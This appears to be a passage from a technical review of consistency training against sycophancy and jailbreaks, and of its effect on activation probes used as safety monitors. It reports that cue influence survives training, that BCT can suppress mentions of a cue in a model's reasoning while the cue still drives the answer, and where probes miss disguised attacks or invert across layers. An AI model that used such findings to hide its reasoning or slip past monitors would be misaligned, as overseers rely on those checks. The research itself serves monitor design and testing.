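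In practice, training leaves some distance between a model's activations on prompts with and without the cue. Even if that distance is small, a probe may still be able to read the cue, because the activations may vary little in other ways too.

The cue's own tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the loss doesn't compare their activations with anything. Those activations may still change, since the same weights process every token and later tokens draw on the cue's tokens through attention. Training could lower the loss by making the cue's tokens less informative, or by making later tokens attend to them less, which would leave the cue readable at its own tokens. Irpan and colleagues left the token embeddings unchanged, so the vectors that enter the first layer still identify every word of the cue. A probe that includes these tokens can therefore probably still detect the cue,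 at least in early layers, but a probe on only the prompt's last token lacks this advantage.

ACT also does not train the activations at response tokens. Each token the model generates can attend to the cue again, so information about the cue may return to those activations.

### What patching and training achieved

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy. They used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another run. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on clean multiple-choice questions, then inserted those activations while the model processed cued versions of the same questions, in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

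The model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time without patching and 86% when the researchers patched every layer. Patching only layer 20, an intermediate layer, gave 65%. Irpan and colleagues conclude that consistency should cover all layers, because a cue has fewer ways to affect the answer when more of the computation matches. They attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model attending to the cue during its response, when patching had stopped. They describe patching every token of the prompt in the text but mention only the shared ending in the diagram's caption, so it is not entirely clear whether they also replaced the activations at the cue.

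Training had smaller effects. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Before training | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

ACT and BCT did about equally well on the four Gemma models. ACT hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most suggestions. After ACT, accuracy on the same questions without a cue fell by 2.4 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.5 points for Gemini, and rose slightly for the other three models.

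On Gemma 2 2B, ACT produced only about two fifths of the improvement that patching every layer did. The trained model evidently did not fully reproduce the patched state, which is another reason to expect traces of the cue in its activations. When the researchers trained only the second half of the layers, the model avoided the suggestion 60.0% of the time instead of 64.0%.

The two methods differed much more on jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to make the model comply. In one set, jailbreaks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.8% of the time before training, 52.2% after ACT and 2.9% after BCT. BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Some jailbreaks add text at the end of the prompt, where ACT's loss covers few tokens. Irpan and colleagues note that this weakens ACT, although ACT still reduced such attacks.

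### Fewer errors without more similar activations

BCT can make a model less sycophantic without making its activations for cued and clean prompts more alike. Irpan and colleagues measured both losses while training Gemma 3 4B. The distance between these activations, which ACT minimises, rose during BCT, and the loss that BCT minimises barely fell during ACT. Some of the rise in distance may come from general changes to the model rather than a stronger trace of the cue. Even so, a model's resistance to a cue is poor evidence that the cue no longer changes its activations.

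Gautam and colleagues found the same division among four methods. Training with ACT, AttCT or MLPCT also lowered the losses of the other two, while training with BCT mainly lowered its own loss. They then measured the average change each method made to Gemma 3 4B's last-token activations on 300 sycophancy prompts. The changes from ACT, AttCT and MLPCT pointed in similar directions. BCT's change was unrelated to these in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and pointed partly the opposite way in deeper layers.

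All four methods nevertheless worked through the residual stream. Blocking the change in the residual stream at any single middle layer removed nearly all of its effect on the answer. The researchers also took a single middle-layer activation from a model trained with one of the three internal methods and inserted it into the original model. On prompts where the original model had given the suggested wrong answer and the trained model the right one, this insertion recovered 78% of the accuracy gain.

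That activation must contain much of the information the model needs to answer correctly. It may also contain the cue, in this case the user's suggestion, since one vector can encode both. Inserting the activation into another model shows how it affects the answer, but testing whether it still encodes the suggestion would require a probe.

Gautam and colleagues' work on prefill attacks shows a limit of comparing activations within a prompt. In such an attack, someone writes the first words of the model's response, for example an agreement to help, and lets the model continue. BCT reduced the effect of these attacks on harmful requests to zero, but they report that the losses of the three internal methods became degenerate and contributed almost nothing. This is probably because these models process text from left to right, so the added words cannot affect the activations of earlier tokens.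 Those activations already match, so the loss has no difference to correct.

### Correct cues lose influence too

A user's suggestion is sometimes right, so a model that judged suggestions well would resist only the wrong ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether consistency training produces such a model. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 questions, each preceded by a suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of them.

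The fairest comparison uses questions that a model answers wrongly without a cue. Each suggestion gave either the correct answer or a wrong answer other than the model's own. Before training, both models followed each kind of suggestion more than half of the time. After training, they followed both kinds much less often, and the rate fell by about the same amount for each. Across the four methods, the drop for correct suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −0.02 to +0.07, where 1 is the full range of the scale.

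This is unsurprising, because a model can minimise all of the training objectives by ignoring the cue. In BCT, the target is the model's answer without the cue. Among the 239 training questions with a correct suggestion, this target differed from the suggestion 144 times for Gemma and 114 times for Llama, so BCT trained the models to reject correct answers in those cases. When the researchers tried BCT targets that took the cue's correctness into account, these mostly weakened the effect on both kinds of cue and did not make the models selective.

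This result does not show whether the cue is still in the activations. Correct and wrong suggestions would lose their influence together whether training erased the cue or left it in the activations but reduced its effect on the answer.

### The effect depends on where the cue is

Moving the cue gives more direct evidence. Gupta, Zhang and Jin placed it before the question (as in training), just before the answer options, just after them, or at the end of the prompt. They measured how often a cue suggesting a wrong answer changed the answer to questions that the original model got right without a cue.

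All four methods worked well when the cue came first. When it came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT reduced cue following by less than a tenth in both models, and BCT made Llama follow cues more than before. RMCT's effect on Llama depended least on the cue's position. After RMCT, Gemma also seemed to resist cues in any position, but mostly because it had come to favor answering D, which makes any suggestion of another letter look ineffective.

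Among combinations of wording and position that the original Llama had followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of the cue-following when the cue came before the options, but only 17% when it came after them. The difference is therefore not simply due to late cues being more persuasive.

For ACT, a plausible explanation is that the model processes tokens from left to right. In training, the cue came before the question and options, so the model could learn to keep the cue from influencing its activations at those tokens. When the cue comes last, the model has already processed the question and options without it, and the last token can draw on the cue directly, so what the model learned to do at the earlier tokens would not help.

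The result at the end of the prompt is fairly conclusive evidence that information about the cue remains in the activations. If a cue changes the model's answer, the activations that produce the answer must differ with and without it. A cue that changes answers almost as often as before training must therefore still affect the activations at the last token almost as often, though a linear probe might not be able to detect it there.

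When the researchers varied the cue's position in training, as Chua and colleagues had done, BCT also worked on cues at the end of the prompt in both models. On Llama, however, its effect on cues at the front fell by half.

### The remaining errors pass through the same heads

The same three researchers had earlier identified a small group of attention heads that carry cues to the answer. Some of these heads, which they call readers, attend from the answer position to the letter that the cue suggests. Others, which they call writers, carry much of the cue's effect on the answer. The group already exists after pretraining, before any assistant training.

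If consistency training had removed this mechanism, the errors that cues still caused would have a different source. To test this, Gupta, Zhang and Jin took the cued prompts that still led to errors after training and patched only these heads, replacing their activations with those from the same prompt without the cue. This corrected between 59.8% and 91.0% of the errors, depending on the model and method, which is similar to the share corrected in the original models. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12.1%.

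Patching can only have an effect if the new values differ from the ones they replace. The heads' activations must therefore still have differed between cued and uncued prompts in a way that determined the answer, so training had not erased the cue on these prompts. Training did make cues change the answer less often overall, so it is best described as weakening the influence of a mechanism that remained in place.

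Most of the errors in this test came from types of cue that the training had not included, such as a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation, so the test provides less evidence about the suggestions the models had been trained to resist. It also covers only the errors that remained after training. On prompts where training succeeded, the cue might have disappeared from the activations at the last token, or it might still be there without affecting the answer.

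Changes in the reader heads' attention may help explain those successes. In Gemma, on the prompts that ACT and AttCT had corrected, these heads attended to the cue about a fifth less than before training. On prompts where the cue still worked, their attention to it fell by 2% or less. About four fifths of the attention remained even where training had succeeded, which suggests some information about the cue still reached the heads. However, attention weights do not measure how much information a head carries, and the researchers describe this evidence as correlational.

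To find which layers had changed the behaviour, the study copied attention weights from the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the reader and writer heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrections, while copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. Most of the correction therefore seems to take place before the cue reaches the heads, which fits with the heads being largely unchanged. A probe might therefore do worse in middle and late layers than in early ones, but the study did not test this with a probe.

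### Models that follow a cue without mentioning it

A cue can also disappear from what the model writes while still affecting its answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may include a remark such as "the user seems to prefer B". BCT trains the model to reproduce a response to the clean prompt. Because that response contains no such remark, the training discourages the model from mentioning the cue as well as from following it.

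Imran and colleagues tested whether one of these effects can occur without the other. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to ignore one type of cue, a short argument for a wrong answer. For BCT, they used 2,048 cued examples and the same number of ordinary instructions. For RMCT, they used only 64 questions but sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, for a total of 16,384 responses. They then tested the models with six types of cue on very difficult exam questions.

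The study measured how often responses mentioned the cue, using only questions where adding it had switched the model's answer to the suggested option. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue substantially less, for the type of cue used in training and on average for the five other types. After RMCT, mentions did not fall significantly for any of the five other types, and for GPT-OSS they rose on average. However, GPT-OSS mentioned the type used in training less often, so rewarding only the answer does not guarantee that a model will keep mentioning the cue.

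In a control experiment, the researchers applied BCT to pairs of identical clean prompts. The models then mentioned cues about as often as before training, so the drop in mentions must come from training on cued prompts rather than from fine-tuning in general.

Random variation complicates the result, because the models sampled their answers. Some switches to the suggested option would have happened without the cue, especially on questions that the models got right less than a fifth of the time. If BCT removed many of the switches that the cue caused, a larger share of the remaining ones would be accidental, and even a model that was entirely open about its reasons would probably mention the cue less often. But RMCT reduced cue following on Llama about as much as BCT did for the five other types of cue, without a comparable drop in mentions. Accidental switches are therefore unlikely to explain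 the whole difference.

If a cue changed the model's answer, the activations must have contained information about it, whether or not the response mentioned it. BCT can therefore hide a cue from someone reading the model's reasoning even though a probe could still, in principle, detect it. Imran and colleagues expect ACT to also make the model less likely to mention cues, because it constrains the activations from which the model generates its reasoning, but they did not test this.

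### Evidence from ordinary post-training

None of these studies reports as a main result how well a probe detects a cue before and after ACT. Indirect evidence comes from studies of ordinary post-training, which compare what probes can detect in the base and post-trained models with how the models answer.

*Represented but misread*, which probed models for a text's authorship, also tested whether they recognise true statements. Some statements contained a negation, such as that a certain Indian city is not in China. In all six model families, probes could tell true from false negated statements almost perfectly, both before and after post-training. But several of the base models answered poorly when asked whether these statements were true. Post-training corrected this by changing how the models used information they already represented.

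Post-training had the opposite effect on answers about authorship. The models had to say whether a person or an AI had written a text, and the paper measures their performance by d′, which is 0 when the answers do not distinguish the two kinds of text and negative when they tend to reverse the labels. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, with decreases in 14 of 18 comparisons, although probes could separate the texts well in every model. Training can evidently make a model's answers reflect a property more or less accurately while probes can read that property both before and after training.

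The study also located these changes by swapping activations between a model's versions before and after a training stage, and did this for authorship in two models. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change in the answers, but swapping them at the text's own tokens did not. In earlier layers, the text's own tokens contributed in one of the two models. If consistency training works similarly, it would mostly change activations at the tokens after a cue and leave the cue readable at its own tokens, as the form of ACT's loss also suggests. But post-training did not penalise differences between activations as ACT does, so the comparison is only suggestive.

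Very little training data can change a model's answers. A further experiment in the study compared a base model fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary conversations with and without 1,994 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles. The added examples improved the model's answers about newspaper and textbook texts and reversed its answers about chat messages. Probe results at the texts' own tokens changed little.

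Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied cues themselves and found that post-training can make some information easier to read from a model's activations. They compared base and post-trained versions of five models on seven types of cue. Four of the base models gave in to cues less than 4% as often as their post-trained versions. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, whose base version gave in more often.

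The researchers grouped cued prompts by whether the cue made a post-trained model change its correct answer. For each type of cue, they took the difference between the two groups' average last-token activations as a direction. On datasets not used to find it, this direction separated the groups with an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Subtracting it from the activations corrected 7% to 20% of cue-induced errors, compared with less than 5% for a random direction, so it has some effect on the answer.

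Base models rarely gave in to the cues, so Gupta and colleagues kept the post-trained models' labels and looked for a new direction in the base models' activations. For suggested answers, the average AUROC was 0.70 in the four base models other than Qwen, compared with 0.83 after post-training. For five other types of cue, it was 0.54 in the base models and 0.73 after post-training. A control on the same questions without cues scored 0.54 for suggested answers and 0.52 for the other types in the base models. Much of the base models' signal for suggested answers therefore came from the cue, but very little of their signal for the other types did.

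They conclude that post-training strengthens the signal three- to fivefold. This estimate errs on the high side because they subtract the effect of the questions' content from the base models' scores but compare the post-trained models only with random directions. The AUROC values themselves still clearly increase.

Both groups of prompts contain a cue, so these probes predict whether a model will give in to a cue, not whether one is present. A probe on a base model could score near 0.5 even if the model represented every cue perfectly, because its activations need not indicate which cues will later mislead its post-trained version. Similarly, if such a probe stopped working after ACT, the model might still represent cues but no longer give in to them.

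## What a monitor needs from the layer it reads

Most of the probes described so far predict a property that a researcher chose in advance, and their test examples resemble their training examples. A monitor seldom has these advantages. The developer may finish training the model before anyone knows what the monitor must detect, and so can't exempt that property from an invariance objective. Harmful requests are also rare, and people who want to evade a monitor write prompts unlike the examples it was fitted to.

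### When the target is rare

In a hypothetical example, a monitor processes 1,000,000 queries, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful queries and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. The developer then trains the model with an invariance objective, after which the monitor catches 60% of the harmful queries at the same false-alarm rate.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries caught | 90 | 60 |
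| Harmful queries missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.89% | 0.60% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.999% | 98.996% |

The monitor misses 30 more harmful queries, four times as many as before. But its accuracy barely changes and the total number of alarms falls by only 0.3%, so someone tracking either number would probably not notice the increase.

AUROC also makes the loss look small. Assume that the scores of harmless and harmful queries both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that their averages are d apart. With the threshold z above the harmless average,

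false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(z), detection rate = Φ(d − z)

The fall in detection then means that d has fallen from 3.61 to 2.58, which lowers AUROC only from 0.995 to 0.966. The developer could restore 90% detection by lowering the threshold, but that would raise the false-alarm rate to 9.7%, or about 97,000 false alarms.

### A probe for cyber-attack requests

Kramár and colleagues tested several designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and selected one for further experiments. The probes Google deployed may differ from that design in some details.

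The selected probe takes the residual-stream vector of every token at one middle layer. A small network turns each vector into y_j, where j is the token's position. An attention head then computes a value v_j = v·y_j and a positive weight α_j, which is proportional to exp(q·y_j), with learned vectors v and q. For every run of ten consecutive tokens, it takes the weighted average

s_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j, with j from t − 9 to t

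The probe's score is the largest such average anywhere in the prompt. The standard version has ten heads.

Taking the largest average prevents a long prompt from diluting a short request. The harmless long prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly program code. A linear probe that averages over all tokens would give a 90-token request hidden in a prompt of that length one ten-thousandth of the total weight. But a longer prompt also offers more chances for a harmless passage to score highly. One variant, which took the highest-scoring single token for each of 20 heads, caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

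The table compares the selected probe with a linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each request. All figures are percentages. The probes' training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no long prompts or jailbreaks.

| Input | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
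| Requests inside long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |

Both probes used the same activations, so the linear probe's failure on long prompts does not mean the layer lacked the information. The selected probe missed more than 40% of the requests rewritten as stories, and it is unclear whether the layer represented those requests differently or the probe had learned too narrow a pattern.

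Because attacks are rare, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when setting each probe's threshold. They also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies clear cases and a language model classifies uncertain ones. Passing 8% of queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide.

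Consistency training could help or harm a monitor like this one. If it made the activations for a disguised attack resemble those for the plain request, a probe trained on plain requests might catch more disguised attacks. But a monitor that detects the disguise itself, perhaps to identify accounts that keep trying jailbreaks, would lose the signal it needs. Kramár and colleagues did not test either case.

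### When unfamiliar inputs look familiar

A developer cannot collect examples of every future attack, so another approach is to flag any input whose representation lies far from those of ordinary inputs. This is called novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection. It fails if the network gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same vectors as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. The clearest evidence about feature collapse comes from image networks.

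van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied networks that feed their features into a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. In a demonstration with two classes of points in a plane, an unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost into a line. A point that had been far from both classes landed on top of one of them. No detector that uses only the network's features could then recognise the point as unusual.

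The training loss encourages this. One of its terms is log |K + σ²I|, where K holds the similarities between the features of the training examples, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the assumed noise. For two examples with similarity k, the determinant is

(1 + σ²)² − k²

With σ² = 0.1, the determinant falls from 1.21 when the two examples are unrelated to 0.21 when their features coincide. The network can therefore lower the loss by removing differences between inputs that it does not need for its predictions. If an unfamiliar input differs from the training data only in those respects, the network maps it to a familiar vector. Nobody chose this invariance, which is much like the ones that make metamers possible.

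The proposed remedy is to make the network f roughly preserve distances:

a ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b ‖x − x′‖, with 0 < a ≤ b

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit prevents small changes in x from causing large changes in f(x). The lower limit also rules out exact invariance, because f(t(x)) must differ from f(x) whenever t changes x. Approximate invariance is still possible if a is small.

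Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, SNGP, in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). SNGP replaces the network's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process and uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each hidden layer can stretch distances. This also limits shrinkage in a residual network, where each block adds a correction g(x) to its input. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c, the triangle inequality gives

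‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖x − x′‖

With c = 0.5, a block can shrink a distance by at most half. The guarantee holds only when c is below 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the normalisation limit to 3 in their method, DUE, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. At that setting, the inequality guarantees nothing. They also point out that the steps that reduce an image's resolution do not preserve distances. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the constraint helps.

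One experiment tested whether the uncertainty of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, could distinguish those photographs from photographs of house numbers. For one Gaussian-process method, AUROC was 0.959 with the constraint and 0.498, about chance, without it. The unconstrained network still classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so high accuracy doesn't rule out this failure. However, the two versions also used different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

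The differences are smaller in a comparison on a single architecture, where an ordinary classifier scored 0.932, SNGP 0.940, DUE 0.958 and an ensemble of five ordinary networks 0.967. The gap between SNGP and the ordinary classifier is within the standard errors. Severe collapse is possible but not inevitable in an ordinary classifier.

The follow-up paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), recommends considering an input's distance from the training data as well as its distance from the decision boundary. This also applies to linear monitors. A logistic regression can assign a query a very high probability of being harmless because w·h + b is very negative, even if the vector h is unlike anything in the probe's training data. A separate distance check could flag such a query, but only if the layer keeps its representation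 distinct from those of ordinary queries.

### Rotated images as the same or as different

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, tested more directly how the choice of invariances affects novelty detection. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on a single CIFAR-10 class, such as cats, and used it to tell new images of that class from images of the other nine. They repeated this for each class and averaged the results. The basic score for an image x is

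s(x) = max_m sim(z(x_m), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖

where z is the output of the projection head and x_m are the training images. A low score suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

Ordinary SimCLR achieved an AUROC of 0.879. Adding rotation to the augmentations, so that the loss pulled rotated copies of an image together, lowered AUROC to 0.765. The researchers' own method, contrasting shifted instances (CSI), instead treats copies rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° as different images and pushes them apart, and also trains the network to identify the rotation. CSI raised AUROC to 0.943.

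Both modified networks trained on rotated images, so the presence of these images cannot explain the difference between 0.765 and 0.943. But CSI also uses a score that combines results from all four rotations. With the basic score, the CSI network reached 0.913, so about half of its gain over ordinary SimCLR came from the combined score.

A standard probe would have missed this improvement. Linear classifiers on SimCLR and CSI networks, both trained on all ten classes without labels, identified the classes with 90.48% and 90.19% accuracy, respectively. A developer who checked only this benchmark might think the choice between the two methods hardly mattered.

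The study does not support avoiding invariance in general. Removing colour distortion from ordinary SimCLR lowered the AUROC for novelty detection from 0.879 to 0.788, and removing random crops lowered it to 0.557. Which transformed copies to treat as different images also depends on the data. On photographs of textures, which look much the same at any angle, treating rotated copies as different made detection worse than ordinary SimCLR, while treating noisy copies as different improved it. Tack and colleagues recommend treating copies as different only when the transformation makes an image look as if it came from outside the training data.

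### Which layer and which token

A monitor also has to read the layer and tokens where the property is accessible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) shows how much this can vary between models. In each of six models, the study used the average difference between last-token activations for deployment and evaluation wording as its probe direction, then tested whether it separated real user conversations from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

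In Nemotron3-49B, however, the last-token probe had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and was close to chance in later ones. A monitor placed at a middle layer, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemini, would have detected almost nothing. Averaging the probe's score over all tokens of the prompt gave an AUROC of about 0.3 from the middle layers onwards. This is far enough below 0.5 to show that the probe separated the two groups but ranked them the wrong way round. The researchers had set the direction and threshold using other benchmarks, and the relationship was reversed on MASK, so a monitor with those settings would have flagged mostly the wrong prompts.

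There is no evidence that invariance training caused this. The researchers say the cause is unclear and suggest that Nemotron's post-training may have spread the signal over more tokens. They did not probe the model before post-training, so they could not test the idea. In the two Olmo models, which they probed at several stages, supervised fine-tuning made the two kinds of prompt easier to separate. It also rotated the probe direction, whose cosine similarity with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger.

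Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, also found that the best layer to probe varied. They trained probes on all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B with six sets of training data. The best probe, at layer 24, reached an AUROC of 0.829. With another set of training data, the best layer was 71, where the probe reached only 0.642. The effects of layer and training data are therefore hard to separate in these results.

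### Testing a monitor before and after training

A developer who wants to add an invariance objective can measure its effect on monitors. Suppose the objective trains a language model to respond to a request the same way with or without a role-play story around it. A suitable test has five steps.

1. List everything that differs between the two versions of the training prompts. Here this includes the story itself, but also length, tone and the number of characters mentioned. Add any of these properties that a future monitor might need.
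2. Build matched prompts that vary one property at a time, using both harmful and harmless requests. Keep all versions of a request in the same part of the data, so that no probe trains on one version and is tested on another. Reserve some kinds of story that the invariance training never uses.
3. Run frozen and retrained probes on every layer of the model before and after training, at several token positions. Do the same for a copy fine-tuned on a similar amount of data without the invariance objective.
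4. Add control tasks with random labels, and train a classifier that uses only the text of the prompts.
5. Compare detection rates at the false-alarm rate that the monitor will use, and check how many individual verdicts have changed.

The fine-tuned copy in the third step shows how much of any change comes from further training in general. Every layer needs testing because fine-tuning can move invariances between layers. In *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023) generated altered images that a given layer of the original network barely distinguished from the unaltered ones, then checked whether layers of the fine-tuned network also treated them alike. Some invariances had moved from deeper layers to earlier ones. The earliest layers had also changed which images they treated alike, although their activations were almost unchanged according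 to a standard similarity measure. A developer therefore can't assume that an early layer is safe, or rely on a similarity score to show that it is.

The text-only classifier shows how well a probe could do using only surface features of the prompts. Nguyen and colleagues compared one of their probes (AUROC 0.816) with classifiers based on prompt length (0.584) and the number of special characters (0.598). These are weak baselines, and Noël's result with word lists suggests that a classifier using all the words would be a harder test. If a text classifier does as well as the probe, it may also be the better monitor, because changes to the model's activations cannot affect it. However, it may take more compute to run, and it cannot detect a property of the model's internal state that does not show in the text.

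Comparing individual verdicts matters because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran the same probes on three language models under different batch sizes and numerical formats. Changes in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. At the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, which is a rough guide to the background level a developer should expect from rounding alone.

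Monitors that read a model's responses also need a control for changes in wording. In Khatri's results, 12.9% of verdicts changed when rounding led the model to write different words, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% when the words stayed the same. Consistency training is meant to change what the model writes, so a probe on the response will receive different text after training. To find out whether the representation has changed too, the developer can feed the same response to the model before and after training.

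The test needs many more harmless prompts than harmful ones. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, an estimate from 1,000 harmless prompts has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and using 10,000 reduces this to 0.1. A hundred harmful prompts are enough to reveal a fall in detection from 90% to 60%, but could easily miss a fall from 90% to 85%.

The right response depends on which probes fail. If only the frozen probe gets worse, the developer can retrain the monitor and choose a new threshold. If retrained probes fail at the monitor's layer but work at an earlier layer or on other tokens, the developer can move the monitor there. If even larger retrained probes fail throughout the model, the developer can use a separate model as the monitor or weaken the invariance objective.

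All of this covers only properties that someone thought to list. The developer can approximate an unknown target by leaving an entire category of harmful request, such as financial fraud, out of both the probes and the list. The developer can then use activations from that category to test whether probes trained on other kinds of harm still catch it, and whether a novelty detector still flags it as unusual. Running both tests before and after the invariance training shows whether the training has made the omitted category harder to detect.
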